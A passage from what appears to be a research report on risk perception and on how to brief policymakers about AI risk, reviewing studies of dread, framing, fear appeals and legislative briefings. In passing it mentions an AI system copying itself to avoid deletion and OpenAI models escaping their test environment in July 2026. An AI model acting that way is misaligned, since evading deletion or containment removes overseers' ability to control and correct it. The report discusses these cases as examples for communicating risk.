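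Fiction about AI can also be optimistic. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study that found four optimistic and four pessimistic themes in British stories about AI. At the House roundtable, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called one company's automated factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. Perhaps fiction does the most harm by making warnings less credible. An official who has seen films about AI may think a sober account of loss of control sounds like a film plot, and be embarrassed to repeat it.

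### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, psychologists including Fischhoff and Paul Slovic began to study why people fear some hazards far more than you would expect from the number of deaths. They asked people to rate each hazard on a series of scales, such as how new it was, how much control the person exposed to it had, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. They found two main groups of scales on which the ratings rose and fell together.

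The first group of scales measures dread. People dread a hazard when they see it as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and imposed without their consent. The second measures how unfamiliar the hazard is, including whether it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. In figures that Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths more closely.

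Dread affects policy preferences as well as rankings. *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (Axios, 2019) describes research in which people designed a low-carbon electricity supply after reading about each technology's emissions and health risks. The researchers estimated that support for nuclear power would be much higher if opinions matched its actual risk.

Dread can be a reasonable response to risk. A society can recover more easily from 10,000 separate accidents that each kill one person than from a single accident that kills 10,000 people in one town. People also have reason to object more strongly to a danger that somebody else has imposed on them than to one they chose. The central claim in warnings about losing control of AI is that people could not stop or reverse the loss, and those are qualities that inspire dread.

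*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a hazard that people see as new and hard to control. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured such perceptions directly in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asking 300 Italian workers in April 2025 to rate seven digital hazards, including generative AI, phishing, malware and identity theft. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, yet the same workers rated its overall risk near the bottom, alongside ordinary web browsing.

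The wording of the questionnaire may explain this. It defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, and named ChatGPT as an example. The workers were rating an office tool they chose to use. A question about a system that copies itself to avoid deletion would probably have put AI elsewhere on the map. Officials hear "AI" used for both, so a briefer who doesn't say which one they mean may be describing the self-copying system to someone who is picturing the office tool.

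Unfamiliarity also seems to matter less than the original theory implied. In the Italian study, ratings of overall risk rose with dread for all seven hazards but were only weakly related to unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI. A single dimension close to dread correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought the hazards were. Newness and unfamiliarity partly merged with that dimension instead of forming a distinct second one. These figures are averages over many raters, so they would predict one official's opinion much less well. They do suggest that explaining what AI is will not necessarily change how worried anyone is about it.

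### Why useful things seem safe

People often judge a hazard by how they feel about it. If they like a technology, they tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic. Actual risks and benefits often go together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous technology that does nothing for them. A strong inverse relationship in people's judgements therefore suggests that their feelings may be shaping their ratings.

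Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When people read that a technology was highly beneficial, they tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about risk. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger when they had to answer quickly, as officials usually do. Several officials told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. If the heuristic affects legislators as it does other people, this lobbying will make AI seem safer to them even if nobody mentions safety.

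Concern about one AI risk can spread to another in the same way. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, people who strongly believed that AI spreads false information had a 56% probability of also fearing that it would become uncontrollable. The two dangers work differently, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

*Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner and colleagues, *AI & Society*, April 2026) compares how experts and the public weigh AI's risks against its benefits. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating jobs to AI destroying humanity. They said how likely each was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. On a scale from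 −100 to +100, the experts rated risk at 19 on average and the public rated it at 35. For benefit, the experts averaged 15 and the public −5.

The researchers then calculated how far a person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall value they placed on AI. With each rating on a scale from −1 to +1, the results were:

Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

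If two members of the public see equal benefits in AI but one rates its risks 0.5 higher, that person would value AI about 0.18 less. For two experts, the difference would be about 0.10. Perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk for the experts (0.623 ÷ 0.195 = 3.2) and about twice as much for the public (0.703 ÷ 0.361 = 1.9).

These figures do not show that the experts had the balance right. How much weight to give a risk is partly a question of values, and people who build a technology may judge it leniently. The expert group was also broad, and 62 of its 119 members described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert. In both groups, people who saw more risk saw less benefit, and the link was much stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.30 for the experts). The affect heuristic would produce this pattern, but a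 survey taken at one point in time can't rule out other causes, such as a general tendency to answer positively or negatively.

Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the data come from early 2023, just after ChatGPT set off a surge of news, and that people gave quick reactions to short descriptions. A similar gap existed later, at least in the United States. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center and the podcaster Robert Wiblin discussed surveys that found a wary public, worried that AI was uncontrollable, and very optimistic experts.

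Officials belong to neither group. In 2023, the local officials were about as pessimistic as the German public, while the state committees focused on benefits. The committees' focus may be partly because 11 of the 18 had economic growth among their aims.

### Small chances of terrible outcomes

Strong feelings can also make people insensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, which is close to the expected loss in each case. When they asked others about a painful electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a danger that was 99 times as likely.

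The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "probability neglect" to people's tendency to react to a danger with little regard for how likely it is, and argued that it leads governments to overreact to vivid dangers. With catastrophic AI risk, it could lead to overreaction or underreaction. An official who pictures extinction clearly may respond in much the same way to a 1% chance and a 20% chance, while one who finds the idea absurd may treat both as zero.

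People do not always neglect probability, however. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks separately. The voters rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. So did 120 AI experts, although the voters thought existential risks more likely than the experts did. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent, and only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts invited took part. The voters evidently could keep likelihood and impact apart when asked about each separately, but people get less help doing so in a frightening conversation.

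### Colleagues, companies and the news

Few officials can check a claim about AI themselves, so they consider who is making it. When García Martínez shows legislators the 2023 statement, they read the list of signatures, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. This is sensible when an official has only ten minutes, but several people may be repeating one source, as when five colleagues mention the same danger after attending the same briefing.

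Officials' choice of whom to consult can also skew their view of AI risk. New Jersey's AI committee took advice from 35 outsiders, and Migineishvili and colleagues counted 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry knows things about AI that nobody else does, but a committee that hears mostly from companies planning to sell AI will learn more about its uses than about the reasons not to use it.

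Some parliamentarians suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. This is a reasonable suspicion, because a company may well gain from seeming to have built something very powerful. García Martínez replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. This addresses the motives of some of the people giving the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are right.

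News reports reach officials even when no briefer does, and they are a sign of what voters care about. García Martínez takes recent articles to meetings and finds that legislators often ask to keep them. Journalists also uncover things that officials need to know, such as the false intelligence report during the war with Iran. But reporters need an event to write about, so a laboratory accident makes the news, while a gradual loss of human oversight across a hundred agencies may never do so. The tone of coverage also changes over time. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of three decades of New York Times coverage that found more optimism than pessimism about AI, and a later study that found newspaper headlines growing more negative after ChatGPT's release.

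*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues including Slovic, sets out the standard theory of how a risk comes to seem larger or smaller as people pass on information about it. An event or scientific finding produces a signal, and scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each pass on part of it and add an interpretation. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further consequences, which can include more news. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and public opposition that cost the industry enormously.

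The April roundtable fits this pattern. Anthropic had recently announced that it was restricting its Mythos model to selected customers because the model seemed able to get past normal cybersecurity. At the roundtable, members of Congress "openly fretted" about such disclosures, though they had probably not examined the model. An article then reported their anxiety, and the Office of Rep. Dave Min put it online, where others could take it as a signal. Each of these accounts may be accurate, but someone who read the article would still know much more about how worried people were than about what Mythos could do.

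The theory also covers perceived risks that shrink. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes that the public and the media tend to discuss hazards that score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and that people often underestimate those low on both. The state committees may be an example of such shrinkage, since the idea that AI might pursue its own goals was common in the research literature but had disappeared by the time they wrote their reports.

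Critics complain that the theory can explain any outcome after the event but predicts very little. It is also hard to apply to AI, because to say that people have amplified a risk, you need to know how big it was to begin with, and experts disagree about that. According to Brauner and colleagues, some researchers argued in 2019 that fear of existential risk from AI owes more to experts' statements than to actual incidents. There have been incidents since then, including the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026, but none has been catastrophic.

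### Whether politicians reason differently

Much of this research is about the public, but politicians have more practice at making decisions and more interest in politics than most people. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people with more education, political interest and knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, and another in which computer science students saw less risk than the general public. So it isn't clear whether officials would see more risk than the public or less, and whether they reason better is a separate question.

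In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. One test concerned framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Most people choose the certain programme. When told instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, most choose the gamble, although only the wording has changed. Framing of this kind strongly affected the politicians in the 2018 study. They were also more inclined than citizens to stick with an existing policy, and to keep spending on a failing project because they had already spent so much.

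Politicians also misread evidence that conflicts with their views. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures on the performance of public service providers. Some saw neutral labels, while others learned which provider was public and which was private. Those who knew were more likely to misjudge which provider performed better when the correct answer went against their opinion of private provision. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this bias, but politicians who received more of it relied more heavily on their existing views.

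Having to explain their reasoning did not help politicians either. Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (2020), asked politicians and members of the public to justify their reading of similar figures. Politicians who had to do so relied more on their political attitudes and less on the figures. They are skilled at defending positions, and may have used that skill to persuade themselves.

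These were survey exercises with nothing at stake. A minister making a real decision has advisers and opponents who can point out a misread table. But legislators often form their first impression of AI alone or in a single meeting, and the experiments give no grounds for expecting them to reason better than their constituents in those conditions.

None of the three studies concerned AI. An attitude can distort how someone reads evidence only if they already hold that attitude. Danish politicians had been arguing about private provision for years, but many of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had barely thought about AI. Until parties settle their positions on AI, politicians may read evidence about it more fairly than they read evidence about schools.

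## What experiments show about the wording of AI risk messages

Changing the wording alone changed the decisions of Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians in Sheffer and Loewen's experiment. Most experiments on warnings about AI have changed more than the wording. A hopeful article about AI risk contains different facts from a frightening one, and a message about jobs describes a different danger from a message about extinction. When one message outperforms another, the cause could be its tone, its facts or its subject.

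### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Their objection assumes that people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms and misinformation, which researchers can test.

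*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

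The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely.

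*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, overstates the study's findings by treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants rated each harm separately and could rate them all as serious, whereas a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

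Experiments with headlines and rating scales cannot settle the institutional question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) instead considers whether extinction talk caused the things its critics blame on it. One of these is the surge of investment in AI, which the release of ChatGPT explains more simply. Briefers can avoid the three features that, according to the paper, could together make extinction talk a distraction: being very abstract, concerning only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly playing down current harms.

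### Fear and efficacy

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna summarises an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read an article only about the dangers of AI, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, a third read an article that moved from fear to hope, and the fourth read nothing. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control.

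The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, the frightening article increased the share who called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal AI agency. Average support for the agency was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

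According to an automatically generated summary under the post, however, a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". The experiment did not find this, so anyone who read only the summary would be misled.

Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and people who thought so were more likely to support it. Fear was also associated with support. This suggests the best message would contain both hope and fear, but the experiment did not vary the two independently. It also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles may have affected the results. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

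Psychologists have studied the combination of fear and efficacy for decades, mostly in health campaigns. Efficacy is the belief that an available action would work and that you are able to take it. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they stop there. If it frightens them, they then judge whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the person warning them is a fraud.

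The parliamentarian who asked García Martínez "what can I do about it?" was making the second judgement aloud. An official who gets no answer may decide that the briefer is a crank. The briefer might mistake this for ordinary dismissal and respond with more evidence of danger, which, according to the model, would make matters worse.

Reviews of the experiments agree that efficacy helps, but differ on what fear does without it. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also conveyed high efficacy, and produced the most defensiveness when it conveyed little. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The much broader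 *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), which covers more than 27,000 people, found that fear appeals had a modest effect on average (about 0.29 standard deviations) and roughly twice as much effect with a statement about efficacy as without one. It identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

The reviews differ partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. Under either reading, someone briefing policymakers should include what they can do about the risk, since nobody has found that telling frightened people this does harm.

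The advice is harder to apply to AI. Quitting removes most of the danger to a smoker, but nobody can measure how much a backbencher's written question reduces the risk of losing control of AI. Experts also disagree about which laws would work. A briefer who exaggerates what a measure would achieve, so that fear will lead to action, replaces one distortion with another. The briefer can still truthfully tell an official that an amendment would force a minister to respond, and that the official has the power to propose one.

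### Vivid and personal stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises Tabi Ward's honours thesis, which tested whether people respond more to one victim than to statistics. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people each read a short story about an AI harm, such as a dangerous chatbot, biased facial recognition or the design of a chemical weapon. One version followed a single victim and the other described the scale of the problem in figures. Both versions raised concern, though the single-victim version raised it by only 0.06 points more on the study's scale (p = 0.016).

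The summary contradicts itself about the reason. According to its text, readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, but a heading in the results calls those stories "LESS vivid". The published coefficients support the text. The researchers coded single victims as 1 and statistics as 2, and estimated the effect through vividness at −0.04. If vividness increases concern, the minus sign means the statistical stories were less vivid. The heading could be right only if vivid stories made people less concerned, in which case the advice in the post's title would be wrong.

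The most compelling story in the set described the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only story that was hypothetical rather than based on a news report. An imaginary victim's death gives readers no information about how likely such an attack is. In a comment on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, one reader argues that concern is a poor goal unless people also understand something true about the world. A vivid story can meet that condition if it accurately shows how the harm would happen and the briefer separately states how likely it is.

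Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, went further and made each participant the main character of a story. Their software asked people about their lives, then helped them write a story in which an event had already happened to them. In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a story by an expert, and another used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

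Writing the story made both risks feel closer to people's own lives than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on policy attitudes were less consistent. Attitudes on satellites shifted by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. Attitudes on science funding shifted by 0.16 and 0.10, and the second shift was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a larger shift on satellites because the subject divides people less, but they also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

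Neither experiment concerned catastrophic AI risk, though a satellite cyberattack is similar in being a technical danger that few people have experienced or thought much about. In both experiments, people who knew little about the issue tended to respond more strongly. In the science funding experiment, the effect on the attitudes of those who knew more was close to zero. If the same is true of AI, personal stories would work best on the officials least able to tell whether a story is realistic. The software also writes as if the event had occurred, so its stories leave out how likely the event is.

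### Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

Campaigners who want action on catastrophic risk disagree about whether to mention it first. ControlAI puts extinction in the statement it asks parliamentarians to sign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns aimed at the public should start with jobs and children instead. Its four authors work for two non-profit groups and a campaign agency.

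A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

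This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them excellent, but it can't show whether any of them works. The survey had no control group that saw no message, and it recorded what people thought would move them, not what they did. All the messages might prompt many people to act, or hardly any. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the issue with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

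With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can noticeably lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, whose score rises to about average when a line about an AI therapist is excluded. The researchers offer psychological reasons for the weakness of extinction messages, such as people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they inferred these from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

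Other studies, including the headline and article experiments, suggest that catastrophic messages change minds. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that after three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a persuasive message can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. The results are consistent with the ranking, since a message about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still be less likely than a message about layoffs to make someone write to Congress.

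The two approaches serve different goals. Trippenbach and colleagues want enough public pressure to overcome the technology lobby. They hope anger over nearer harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. These measures might also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that the pressure could instead produce only age limits on chatbots. ControlAI wants legislators to take a public position on superintelligence, which they can hardly do without hearing about it. A survey of voters' motives is weak evidence about how to brief a legislator in private.

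#### When changing the subject becomes distortion

Nearer harms are real, and describing them accurately distorts nothing. It becomes a problem when the briefer's main worry is loss of control but the official leaves believing that the experts were warning about unemployment. The official may then sensibly fund retraining, which does nothing to keep a powerful AI system under control, and may feel tricked on learning what the briefer was mainly worried about.

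Leading with extinction can also mislead if it implies that most AI experts worry about it most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, participants chose the three of 24 AI risk areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The top five were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (tied at 21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single risk dominated. Neither employment nor AI pursuing its own goals was in the top five. A longer time horizon might have produced a different list.

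Weapons seem like a reasonable compromise for the opening subject. They topped the experts' list, could cause a catastrophe in the full sense, and did better than existential risk in the American survey. But the briefer would still have to explain loss of control separately. The briefer could instead open with loss of control and make it concrete, for instance by describing how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026. The American survey predates that incident, so its extinction messages could not use it as an example.

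#### A reassuring definition

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, offers the clearest example of a message that works by changing the subject. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, wanted people to see biased AI as a matter of justice. It advises communicators to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. It explains that people can focus on what they can control when their existential fears are "pushed to the background".

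The research involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message about AI, usually about bias, and a control group read nothing. The institute's brief reports the direction of the effects, but their sizes appear only in graphs in a supplement. The definition led people to reject some misconceptions, such as the idea that AI is always accurate. In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured to hear that it is not conscious.

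They had no good reason to be. The definition corrected one false belief but left people relying on another, that only a conscious machine could escape control. This may be acceptable if the aim is to talk about bias in policing. But for an official who must decide about catastrophic risk, it is a distortion that causes too little alarm. The definition would probably still have scored well in a test of how reassured people felt.

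Messages about present harms are not necessarily more accurate than messages about the future. One of the institute's sample messages says that low past spending leads health insurers' AI systems to label Black patients high-risk and deny them care. In the best-known real case, which Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019, an algorithm instead treated low spending as a sign of low need, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients and offered fewer of them extra help. A health regulator could immediately correct an official who repeated the sample message.

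### When a warning becomes a reason to race

A defence minister who hears only that superintelligence may arrive within a few years could decide that their own country had better build it first. There is a case for speeding up if whoever builds superintelligence can control it, because coming second to a rival could be disastrous. But winning the race gains nothing if nobody can control it, and the message "Superintelligence is coming" leaves out that possibility.

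Some officials have endorsed a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire it. The report shows what an official body may conclude once it accepts that such AI is possible, but it isn't evidence that warnings about extinction caused the recommendation, because the commission's job is to focus on competition with China.

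People may respond this way even when they understand the whole warning. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In Witte's terms, Altman saw a severe threat and no effective way to stop the technology, and chose the one action that seemed open to him.

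Racing is a common metaphor in discussions of AI. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners and others in Europe and the United States. Four sets of metaphors dominated: a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war, and the construction of a building. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates about the technology. Both studies describe how people talk about AI, but neither tested what listeners conclude from a warning. The idea that warnings cause racing therefore remains an interpretation, supported by a plausible mechanism and a few cases.

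If the interpretation is right, a briefer should never describe AI's future power without also saying that experts doubt anyone could control it, and how seriously they disagree. The briefer should also explain how rival countries might verify a limit, for example by counting AI chips. Researchers could test this by giving some officials only the claim about power and others the fuller version, then asking both groups whether their government should speed up. They need to ask this explicitly because asking only about support for regulation or a pause could miss people who came away wanting to win the race. A person can favour both regulation at home and a race with China.

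### Who took part and what the studies measured

The participants in all of these message experiments were members of the public, most of them American and many recruited from paid online survey panels. They read alone for a few minutes, and the researchers usually questioned them right afterwards. An official, by contrast, can interrupt, check a claim with a colleague and ask what the briefer wants, and may hear the opposite case from a lobbyist the next day. Experiments on legislators mostly test whether their offices respond to a message.

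The outcomes measured in these experiments also don't show whether participants understood how people might lose control of an AI system well enough to explain it. Hoes and Gilardi measured how capable people thought AI was of causing harm, and how likely and serious they thought that harm was. Johanna measured perceived risk, policy support and intentions, Ward measured concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people thought would move them.

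The FrameWorks Institute gave 250 people nine statements about AI before and after they each read one of a set of definitions, and found that their answers improved. Because everyone read a definition, there was no control group to show whether answering the same questions twice would have had some effect by itself. The institute also scored some disputed matters as if they were settled. For example, it counted agreement that AI "can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, although philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it could. None of the statements covered what an AI system might do if its goals differed from those its developers intended.

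## Briefings and the people who give them

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI and invite them to a webinar. They randomly varied what the emails contained, as they explain in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Some emails told a story. In a blog post about the study, the researchers give the example of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. Other emails offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control version gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured engagement by tracking clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and attendance.

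Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control version and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as a tie. Both figures are relative increases, so 34% could mean that four offices in every hundred responded instead of three. The choice between competition and ethics made no difference for either party. The experiment measured interest, not persuasion, although the blog post calls stories "at least as persuasive as expert information". A staffer can click on a story about a wrongful arrest without the legislator changing their mind. The control email also gave readers less reason to click.

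Trials on other subjects suggest that what catches a legislator's attention depends on the legislator. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes an experiment that emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood adversity. Adding figures on what the problem cost their own state led more Democrats to open the message, but not more Republicans. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* covers five trials of emails about substance use, sent to legislators already known for championing the issue. A story may not work as well on a legislator who has never thought about the subject.

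### Briefing legislators in person

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) briefed legislators face to face and then recorded which bills they supported. Zelizer was an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a US state legislature whose members had few staff. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four bills at random and explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, with a one-page report on each. The other 12 bills were the comparison.

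Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills covered in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. The bills in each briefing were chosen at random, so the briefings probably caused the difference.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and its briefing covered the flaw. Among the legislators Zelizer had not briefed on the bill, about 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those Zelizer had briefed. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators took in what the briefing said and were not just responding to the attention. Zelizer finds this reassuring, but the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have opposed the bill over a fault it no longer had. Anyone who briefs officials on AI should expect first impressions to last in the same way, and a description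 of what AI systems can do may be wrong within months.

The briefings mostly influenced legislators who usually backed the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on those who seldom did. They seem to have helped legislators act on existing leanings. Many legislators in this state share an office suite, and having an officemate who attended a briefing was nearly 80% as effective as attending one, but only for bills that reached the floor. In a separate experiment, new legislators from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills together. Support for those bills rose, most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

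Veterans' bills are popular, and Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something like Obamacare. Catastrophic AI risk is less familiar than veterans' benefits and, in most legislatures, less partisan than Obamacare, so it is unclear which comparison fits better.

A later experiment in the same legislature tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had a caucus staffer brief some legislators on veterans' bills while an outside advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned there and had good relationships with members. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in their offices, and had no detectable effect. The staffer raised support by about four percentage points. That estimate is adjusted because the staffer had,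 by chance, been assigned some popular bills. Three further experiments, in which professional lobbyists emailed legislators in another state about higher education, also found no effect.

The experiment used only one staffer and one advocate, so the difference could be due to the individuals. Camp and colleagues also tested lobbying late in the process, when most of the bills' content was settled, and lobbyists may have more influence earlier. Still, the experiment shows why judging a campaign requires a comparison group. Some of the legislators the advocate met went on to support his bills, but at no higher a rate than legislators nobody had briefed. Without that comparison, he could easily have taken credit for all of that support.

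### How officials weigh new evidence

A briefing usually adds to beliefs that an official already holds. How far the new evidence should move them depends on how precise it is and how sure they were before. Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, puts it like this for a simple case:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + study's variance)

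Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by two percentage points, with a standard deviation of one. A study then finds a rise of four points. If the study's standard deviation is also one, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be three. If the study's standard deviation is two, k falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 2.4.

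*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared real people with this rule. The 400 respondents came mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Respondents estimated how likely various effects of a development programme were, saw new results, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how good the results were and how wide their confidence intervals were.

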